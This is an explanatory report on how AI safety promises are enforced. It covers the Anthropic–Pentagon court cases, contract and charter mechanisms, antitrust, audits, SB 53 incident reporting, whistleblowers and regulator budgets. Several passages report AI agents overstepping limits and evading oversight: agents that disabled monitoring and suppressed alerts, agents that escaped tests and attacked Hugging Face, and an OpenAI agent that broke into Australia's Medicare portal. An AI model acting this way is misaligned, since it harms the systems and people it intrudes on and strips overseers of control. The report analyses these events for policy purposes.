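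Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "we are very close here".

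Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the company presented evidence it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Keeping the two restrictions could therefore cost Anthropic far more than the $200 million value of the agreement that contained them.

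#### Why two courts reached opposite results

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | Sabotage or similar subversion by "an adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
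| Notice | The government should have let Anthropic respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation and wider boycott set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic. She considered it undisputed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company.

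The majority in Washington did not need to find bad intent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as holding that the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions. They reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using an old version forever. On this reading, a developer can be a supply chain risk because it trains its model to refuse certain tasks.

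Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covered deception and subversion but not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading seems to fit a supply chain security statute better, because a buyer that knows about a restriction from the start can plan around it or choose another supplier. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would likewise have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation.

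The disagreement is over what the government may do to a supplier that insists on the restrictions. Neither court decided that the restrictions themselves were invalid. If the majority's ruling stands, a company can still write a safety restriction into a defence contract, but the department can respond by excluding the company from its supply chain.

#### Where the dispute stands

Both rulings are in effect. Lin's order protects Anthropic from the general boycott and from the designation under section 3252, but the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the department's systems and its contractors' work on those systems. The government's appeal of Lin's earlier preliminary injunction was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

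On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

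A final victory in court might not bring the department back as a customer. MeriTalk reports that Lin's ruling does not require the department to use Claude, and that Michael said in June it was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Claude.

#### OpenAI's different approach

OpenAI made its own agreement with the department as Anthropic's relationship with it collapsed. The clause OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* allows use "for all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to permit. OpenAI also lists three red lines, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces in *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

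OpenAI relies more on controlling the system than on the contract's wording. The models run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates and updates, and the company says this will let it check for itself that nobody crosses the red lines. If that works, OpenAI will have the information that Anthropic lacked and could block a forbidden request without suing.

There are two reasons for caution. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes the guardrails as rooted in existing law and the department's own policies, so they may do little about Amodei's concern that lawful surveillance could still be dangerous. The department could also use the D.C. Circuit's reasoning against OpenAI, because a supplier that can change its filters during an operation has more power to deny the military a function than Anthropic had. If OpenAI used that power over the department's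 objection, the department could argue that OpenAI too was a supply chain risk.

The public gained little from Anthropic's refusal if the department can get the same service elsewhere. The company kept its promise at considerable cost. But the people the surveillance restriction was meant to protect had no right to enforce it against the department or to demand the same restriction from the next supplier.

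### Drafting a clause that someone would enforce

Lawyers can address most of these weaknesses. A contract can name an outside body as a third-party beneficiary, which lets that body sue even if the customer would rather not. The contracting parties can often change a beneficiary's rights before the beneficiary has relied on them, but US courts will generally respect a term that forbids such changes.

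The parties can also agree in advance how much a breaching party must pay, so that no one has to prove a loss. They can place the money in escrow, where a neutral agent holds it until one side has earned it. Step-in rights are a stronger remedy. Lenders on large construction projects, for example, often have the right to take over a failing contractor's role. An AI contract could similarly let a cloud provider take control of a model only to switch it off, which is safer than handing over the weights.

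A clause that combines these tools might read:

> The Developer will run the tests in Schedule A on every model, including retrained versions of older models, before anyone outside the testing team uses it. The Developer will send the full results to the Safety Trustee at least seven days before that use begins. If the Developer breaks this promise, the cloud provider will switch the model off until the tests are complete, and the escrow agent will pay the Trustee $100 million. The Trustee may inspect the Developer's records and enforce this clause in court. Nobody may change or waive this clause without the Trustee's written consent. The Developer will pay the Trustee $3 million a year for this work.

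The duty specifies which models need testing and when, and it covers models that only the company's own staff use. But the developer only has to run the tests, not pass them, which is a serious gap. A developer could record an alarming result, send it to the Trustee and release the model a week later. To close the gap, Schedule A would have to define what counts as failing a test, and developers have found it hard to set such thresholds even for themselves.

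The Trustee has standing, and its inspection rights give it a way to find a breach. It would still depend on the developer to keep honest records. Its budget would pay for about ten specialists at $300,000 each, which is probably enough to supervise one company. The developer should have to pay several years in advance so that it could not withhold the Trustee's funding during a dispute.

The sanction would deter a breach under the invented figures used earlier, in which skipping a test gains the developer $50 million. If the Trustee had a 0.9 chance of detecting a breach and a 0.9 chance of proving it, the expected cost would be 0.9 × 0.9 × $100 million, or $81 million. The shutdown would also reduce the gain.

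A court might refuse to award the $100 million. US judges enforce agreed damages that reasonably estimate a loss that is hard to measure, and strike down those meant to punish. The hospital group's own loss from a skipped test might be close to nothing. English courts are more flexible because the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015 that such a sum can stand if it is proportionate to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept.

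A safer method is to make the tests a condition of payment. An investor putting $10 billion into a developer in stages could hold back the last $1 billion until the Trustee confirmed that the tests were complete. The developer would lose nothing it had already earned, so withholding the money would look less like a punishment. The hospital group, with $2 million a year to spend, could not offer an incentive that large.

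The main obstacle is finding a party with both the power and the will to insist on the clause. Investors usually gain from an early release. Cloud providers earn money when customers use the model, and some are also investors. Government buyers have the most obvious public interest in testing, but the Pentagon used its bargaining power in 2026 to remove restrictions.

### What a charter can enforce

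Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business. This form of company may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Both are registered in Delaware, where directors of such companies must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter.

The duty to balance is easy to satisfy. Directors meet it if their decision was informed and free of conflicts of interest, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. Anthropic's directors could defend removing the company's pause promise by citing its published reasoning about careless competitors, and they would very likely win.

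Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty, and in a private company they need at least 2 per cent of the shares between them. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, 2 per cent would be worth $28 billion. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. A campaign group with a wealthy donor could afford that, but it would still have to show that the directors had failed a lenient test. Delaware's courts have decided very little about this duty.

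A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Elon Musk founded xAI as a benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had dropped the status by May 2024, and few outsiders had noticed.

#### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the board. If the trustees thought the directors were neglecting safety, they could gradually replace the ones they had elected. This power is more practical than a shareholder suit because the trustees do not have to prove that anyone broke the law.

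The trustees of Anthropic's trust cannot directly order a test or stop a release. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company and some long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but members of the public cannot. No court case over the agreement is publicly known.

The trust's power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports may do more good than its votes, because trustees who read a critical review can question directors long before a dispute reaches court.

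#### The conditions on OpenAI's recapitalisation

OpenAI began as a non-profit, so its plan to reorganise its business was subject to scrutiny by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. They investigated the plan and allowed it to proceed in October 2025, after the company made concessions. The California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

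Under the conditions, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty to balance the two, because a director could not use revenue to justify a rushed release.

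The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the business to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and attends the business's board meetings as an observer rather than a director. OpenAI also agreed to notify the states of significant changes to its governance.

Either the Foundation or the attorneys general could enforce this arrangement without finding a customer whom the company misled. The Foundation can replace directors or bring a shareholder suit, since it owns far more than the required 2 per cent. State law lets the attorneys general sue when a charity's directors misuse its assets or abandon its purpose.

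The Foundation's independence is doubtful. When the recapitalisation closed, almost everyone on its board was also a director of the business it was meant to control. The conditions required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not also on the business's board, and Kolter counted as one of them. People who approved a release as directors of the business are unlikely to reverse that decision as directors of the Foundation.

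The committee did not stop the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, despite the model's "Critical" cyber rating and the recent attack on Hugging Face. The committee may have had good reasons, such as new safeguards, but publishing those reasons would make its judgment easier to trust.

The attorneys general do not appear to have used the conditions either. California's November suit names the Foundation but relies on other laws, possibly for tactical reasons. The state could use evidence from that case to ask whether the directors considered only the mission when they restarted tests from which agents had already escaped.

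Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit and donated to it, sued in 2024 to enforce its older promises, arguing that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. Musk's claims rested largely on what the founders had told him as a donor, so they were a poor test of whether the conditions two states later negotiated can be enforced.

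### Antitrust limits on agreements between developers

An agreement among all the leading developers to pause would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, but it could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing and many limits on output, without considering their benefits. For other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

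If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to withhold their next models for six months, a customer could call this a limit on output. The companies could face criminal fines of up to $100 million each and private suits for three times the customers' losses, and their executives could go to prison.

AI companies that agreed to pause development could not rely on safety as a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. Their professional society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful, a judgment the court left to Congress. Companies defending a pause agreement would need to make much the same argument, that competition leads to dangerous AI models.

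Narrower cooperation carries much less antitrust risk. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, which gave customers more information without restricting what either company sold. Developers can also write common testing standards if the process is fair. In 1988, the Supreme Court refused to protect steel companies from an antitrust suit after they had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic electrical conduit out of a widely used safety code.

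The companies may lobby together for a law requiring all of them to pause, and each may independently decide to pause. Conditional promises are harder to classify. In 2010, the Federal Trade Commission charged U-Haul with inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. A developer that announced "we will delay if our rivals do" would have a better motive and be speaking to governments as well as competitors, but its lawyers would still worry that the announcement resembled U-Haul's invitation.

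Government encouragement does not remove the antitrust risk. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known of it and approved. The promises in the White House Accord, such as hiring an auditor, carry little risk because they do not limit what the companies sell. A joint pause would need firmer protection. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, might provide it, because the act gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government has formally approved and supervises.

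Without such protection, a pause agreement would also be nearly useless as a contract. Courts do not enforce illegal agreements, so if one developer released its model early, the others could not sue it for breaking the pause.

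## How breaches are found: audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

A regulator, customer or trustee can enforce a safety promise only after learning that the company broke it. Most of these promises concern work inside the company, such as which tests its staff ran or how closely they monitored a model in training, so outsiders usually see only what the company publishes. The Midas Project noticed OpenAI's missing risk tiers by comparing public documents. That method would not expose a company that skipped a test but reported completing it.

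Secrecy also raises the penalty needed to deter a breach. In the earlier hypothetical example, a penalty of about $334 million was enough when the chance of detection was 0.3. If that chance fell to 0.01, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion. Audits, compulsory incident reports and whistleblowers can all raise the chance of detection.

### What an auditor could find

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column of the table below applies their account to a company that promised to test each model for loss of control but skipped the test for one.

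| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can use | Would the auditor notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Only if the documents had an obvious gap |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of test logs, release decisions, wider interviews | Probably, if the sample included that model |
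| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model and all relevant records, with continuous monitoring | Almost certainly, barring a very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware itself, unannounced inspections | Yes, even if the company tried to hide the model |

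The biggest practical difference is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor mostly takes the company's word for what it did. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and compares its release checklists with what staff say happened. This can expose sloppiness or cherry-picked results, but neither level of audit is likely to uncover deliberate fraud.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately, expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year, and thought the two higher levels might be possible during 2027 with heavy investment. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Finding qualified people is a bigger obstacle than cost, which should not stop those companies. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even $5 million a year is only about two hours of Anthropic's revenue at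 the spring 2026 rate.

An auditor can also assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. Developers keep research versions, customer versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test with the usual filters off, so an auditor who had examined only ChatGPT could have given it a good report that same week. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

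### What outside evaluators see now

Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025. A few could test models early or see some internal material. They usually worked under confidential contracts, examined a model once, and paid little attention to how the company managed risk. Some developers did not name their evaluators. Brundage and colleagues considered METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk to be among the first AAL-1 audits.

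Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that transparency reports under California's SB 53 must disclose whether a company used third-party evaluators. But the company does not have to use any, and readers may not learn what the evaluators could see.

Governments also test models. A 2026 executive order invited some US developers to give federal evaluators limited access shortly before release. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that such reviews help officials understand a risk but don't hold anyone to a standard. The organisation promotes industry self-regulation as the alternative, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the distinction is sound because an official who finds a problem during a voluntary review may have no rule to apply to it.

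### Measuring the Accord against the four levels

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the White House Accord's auditors are supposed to assess controls on both a model's training and its deployment. An auditor would need at least AAL-2 access to check that these controls work in practice, and something close to AAL-3 to check them for every model.

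The Accord does not specify a level. A company could hire a firm to question one finished model for three weeks and plausibly claim to have complied. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying in December that the auditors would "monitor model safety". That wording suggests continuing work, but the statement does not guarantee them the access to do it.

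Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm could help design a company's controls and then certify them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that rules would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers work in the business they want regulated, and strict qualifications could keep out cheaper rivals. But the worry about undercutting is realistic, because a firm offering a thorough audit for $1 million will struggle to win the work if a $300,000 audit satisfies the Accord.

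As of 6 December, none of the six companies appeared to have named its auditor, and the deadline for hiring one is the end of the year. Their choices will show how seriously they take the requirement. A contract that let the auditor interview staff, inspect unreleased models and publish its conclusions would matter much more than how well known the auditor is.

AI companies may end up helping to decide who can audit them, without federal oversight. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a standards body by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The body would reportedly certify outside auditors and set standards for reporting incidents. The companies first wanted the federal government to oversee it, but that plan stalled inside the administration.

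### Objections to private audits

#### The company pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client for next year's contract has a reason to go easy on it this year. Brundage and colleagues support banning fees tied to a favourable result, but accept that a ban does not solve this problem. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, refuse consulting work for companies they audit, and wait before moving between jobs at the auditor and the audited company. They say lead auditors should hold no direct shares in the company.

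The small number of clients makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. A firm that audited all six Accord companies for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get about 17 per cent from each. It would need clients outside frontier AI to stay below either limit.

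Changing who pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The experiment randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors check some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. Because the experiment changed several things at once, payment may explain only part of the improvement. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether an AI model might escape. Still, the experiment is good evidence for paying auditors from a central fund, which is part of the appeal of proposals for a fee-funded regulator of AI auditors.

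#### Auditors might leak secrets

Model weights are worth stealing, and every person with access is another possible source of a leak. The risk is small at AAL-1, where the auditor mostly queries the model from outside, but it grows as auditors get the access that makes an audit useful. Companies already manage a similar problem in mergers, where a separate team examines a rival's confidential records in a closed environment. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises using monitored computers.

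Software may eventually reduce the risk further. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's material, but only on small models not in commercial use. Audits of the largest models will probably have to rely on guarded rooms and legal penalties for some time. The remaining risk is a reason to vet auditors carefully but not to keep them out, since developers already trust many employees and suppliers with sensitive material.

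#### Audits can become box-ticking

An auditor can complete every step on a checklist and still miss the danger. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold turned out to be missing. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. The *Financial Times* reported that for part of that time EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of checking directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money.

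AI auditors should get evidence from its source. A signed statement that staff ran a loss-of-control test is weak evidence, like Wirecard's paperwork. The original logs are better, and rerunning the test is better still. Auditors also need freedom to investigate unexpected problems outside the agreed scope.

Even a good audit goes out of date when a company updates its model, as Google did with Deep Think. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate lapse automatically when the company makes a material change. Companies may update models every few weeks, so the definition of "material" would determine how often a new audit was needed.

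### What California requires companies to report

SB 53 gives the state some information without waiting for an audit. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law has four categories:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
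- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the last category can apply before anyone is harmed, and it excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. It might cover the OpenAI agents that suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, but the state would have to show that their behaviour increased the risk of a catastrophe.

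In California, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours (Mayer Brown, 2025). New York's RAISE Act will set a general deadline of 72 hours. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a California report must give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The report can be very brief, so the state may have to ask for the evidence separately.

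Large developers also send the emergency office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The bill text published by the law firm Sidley also requires a way for members of the public to report incidents. If an AI agent attacked a company's servers, the company could therefore alert the state itself, provided it knew who was responsible.

Very little of this reaches the public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests and, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, limits access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The emergency office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips'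 *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Confidentiality encourages companies to be candid and keeps attackers from learning about a flaw before someone fixes it. But customers will not learn which developer had the accident, so reporting it does little harm to the company's reputation.

A wider reporting duty would be hard to draft. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework for frontier AI, warned in June that the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident under a cybersecurity law passed four years earlier. If the definition is too broad, officials will receive more trivial reports than they can handle. California avoided that problem by not requiring reports of most near misses, but these are often the earliest sign that a company's controls are failing.

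### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government took three months to find out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

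| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieved public and non-public data from the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a security flaw | 88 |
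| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where it stayed for almost 36 hours. The agency could have passed the news on faster, but it was responsible for only nine of the 92 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

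The damage seems to have been limited. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had viewed patients' records, and Albanese initially said that nobody was believed to have lost personal information. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems.

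SB 53 would probably not have required a report of this incident. Nobody died or was injured, the harm was far from catastrophic, and the agent broke into someone else's server rather than deceiving OpenAI to escape its monitoring. A California State Assembly analysis says incident reporting is meant to ensure that officials track "severe or high-risk events" and respond in time. An AI agent hacking a foreign government seems close to what most people would consider such an event, but the legal definition is much narrower.

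If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it emailed Australia. But the report would have gone to California's emergency office, and SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the victim, so Australia could still have heard nothing until September.

The 15 days also begin only when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI found this one 54 days into the delay, while reviewing what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so those days would not have counted. A company can therefore meet the deadline even if poor monitoring keeps it from noticing an incident. An auditor who tested the monitoring in June might have found the weakness earlier, whereas a shorter deadline would have affected only the 29 days after OpenAI recorded the breach. Europe would have the same problem even if courts settled what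 counts as a serious incident, because the deadlines in the Code of Practice also run from when the company learns of the event.

### Whom the law protects for speaking up

Employees may know about a skipped test when no outsider does. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

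Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the whistleblower every month. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

The definition leaves out many people who might see a breach. An engineer who runs the data centre could discover that colleagues had trained an unreported model, but might not count as responsible for safety. The definition also leaves out contractors who test models, because they are not employees. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who tells the government about a suspected violation of a statute, so it would protect the engineer if the hidden model broke the company's published framework, but not if the conduct was dangerous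 and legal. A company that deletes a promise from its framework may therefore also remove protection from an employee who would have reported the breach.

SB 53 does not protect anyone who goes to the press, or to a foreign government that an AI agent has hacked. An OpenAI employee who learned of the Medicare breach in August could have told California's Attorney General with some confidence of being protected, but could not have relied on SB 53 after telling the Australian government. The reason for this limit is that an employee could expose trade secrets or an unpatched flaw. Protecting disclosures to listed recipients, including the affected organisation, would address most of that concern.

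European law is broader. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it can protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The Commission runs a tool for reporting breaches of the Act anonymously. It is less clear how much the directive would help someone who works in San Francisco, where most of the relevant evidence is. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections of its own.

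Legal protection may also be too weak to overcome the financial pressure to stay quiet. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. It said it had never taken anyone's shares. Even without such agreements, employees who own stock lose money if their warning lowers the company's value, and compensation for retaliation may take years to arrive.

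A reward could offset some of that loss. Under federal securities law, whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, but a safety breach qualifies only if it also violates securities law, for example because the company lied to investors about its testing. SB 53 offers no reward, and even 30 per cent of its maximum penalty of $1 million would be $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for people who reveal hidden computing power or theft. Bounties could attract false accusations, so whoever offers them should pay only after an investigator has confirmed the claim.

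## The staff and budgets of enforcement bodies

A tip from an auditor or a whistleblower is of little use unless someone at an enforcement body has time to follow it up. Governments have put very different amounts of money and staff into regulating and testing frontier models, and the bodies with the most AI specialists do not always have the power to penalise a company.

### Who has the money and staff

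The EU AI Office employs more than 140 people, but not all of them enforce the law. According to the European Commission, some work in units such as "Excellence in AI and Robotics". Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that more than 40 work in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined total of 71 for that unit and the regulation and compliance unit, and says the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027.

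California's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, estimated that it would need $2 million a year and eight posts to carry out SB 53, according to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The posts included attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The department was then expecting to handle incident reports, but the final law gave that job to the Office of Emergency Services, so enforcement may cost less than estimated.

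The FTC is far larger, but it enforces or administers more than 80 laws. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* describes cases about robocalls, concert tickets and gym memberships, so only a fraction of its consumer-protection staff can be working on AI.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the federal government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research and standards agency, and cannot punish anyone. CSIS reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate models before release. Congress allocated CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), though *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11 million. For 2027, the update lists a request for $28 million, while the House Science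 Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the requested total at $27 million.

The UK's AI Security Institute calls itself a research organisation within government, and it has no power to penalise companies either. DSIT, its parent department, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute grew out of a taskforce that received an initial £100 million in 2023. Voss, the member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI liability directive, wrote in early 2025 that the institute seemed to have more than 150 staff, though this is an outsider's figure and probably out of date.

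New York does not appear to have announced a budget or headcount for its new office, although the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Body | Money | Staff | Year and source | Can it impose or seek a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Staff figures only | More than 140, with 71 in the two enforcement units | 2026; Pisonero Hernández, Politis | Yes, the Commission can fine developers |
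| California Attorney General, work on SB 53 | $2 million a year (estimated need) | 8 posts (estimated need) | 2025; California Assembly Appropriations Committee | Yes, by suing |
| New York's office under the RAISE Act | None announced | None announced | December 2026 | The state's Attorney General can sue over a broken framework |
| FTC, all work | $383.6 million | 1,183 posts requested, 583 of them for consumer protection | Money 2026, staff 2027; FTC | Yes, but seldom for a first deception |
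| CAISI | $10–11 million; $27–28 million requested | 34 new posts requested for AI work | Money 2026, requests 2027; Gates and Szakal, House Science Committee | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million (initial funding, not a yearly budget) | More than 150 | Money 2023, staff early 2025; Voss | No |

The FTC, which can sue companies, has the largest budget in the table, about 35 times CAISI's. Governments therefore do not always give more money to testing than to enforcement.

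When the comparison covers only money and staff devoted to AI, however, the bodies without the power to punish seem to have more resources. The UK institute has about twice as many people as the EU's two enforcement units, even by its old staff figure. In the United States, CAISI received at least five times as much money as California's Department of Justice said it needed for SB 53, and the 2027 request would raise that to about 14 times.

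This is partly because testing is expensive. A team that probes models for dangerous abilities needs engineers and a lot of computing power, whereas a prosecutor can sometimes build a case from a company's own documents. Testing and enforcement also overlap in Europe, where the AI Office can evaluate a model and then use the results in a case. The staffing gap between the AI Office and the UK institute has also been narrowing. When Voss compared the two, only about 30 of the AI Office's 85 staff were working on the AI Act, a fifth as many people as the UK institute had in total.

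### Why enforcement gets little money

#### Laws that come without funding

In August 2025, California's legislature considered two AI bills, and the Attorney General's department said it could not carry out either without extra money. SB 53 gave the Attorney General a new law to enforce. SB 69 would have given him a team with AI expertise, for which his department wanted 28 posts and $7 million a year, according to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025).

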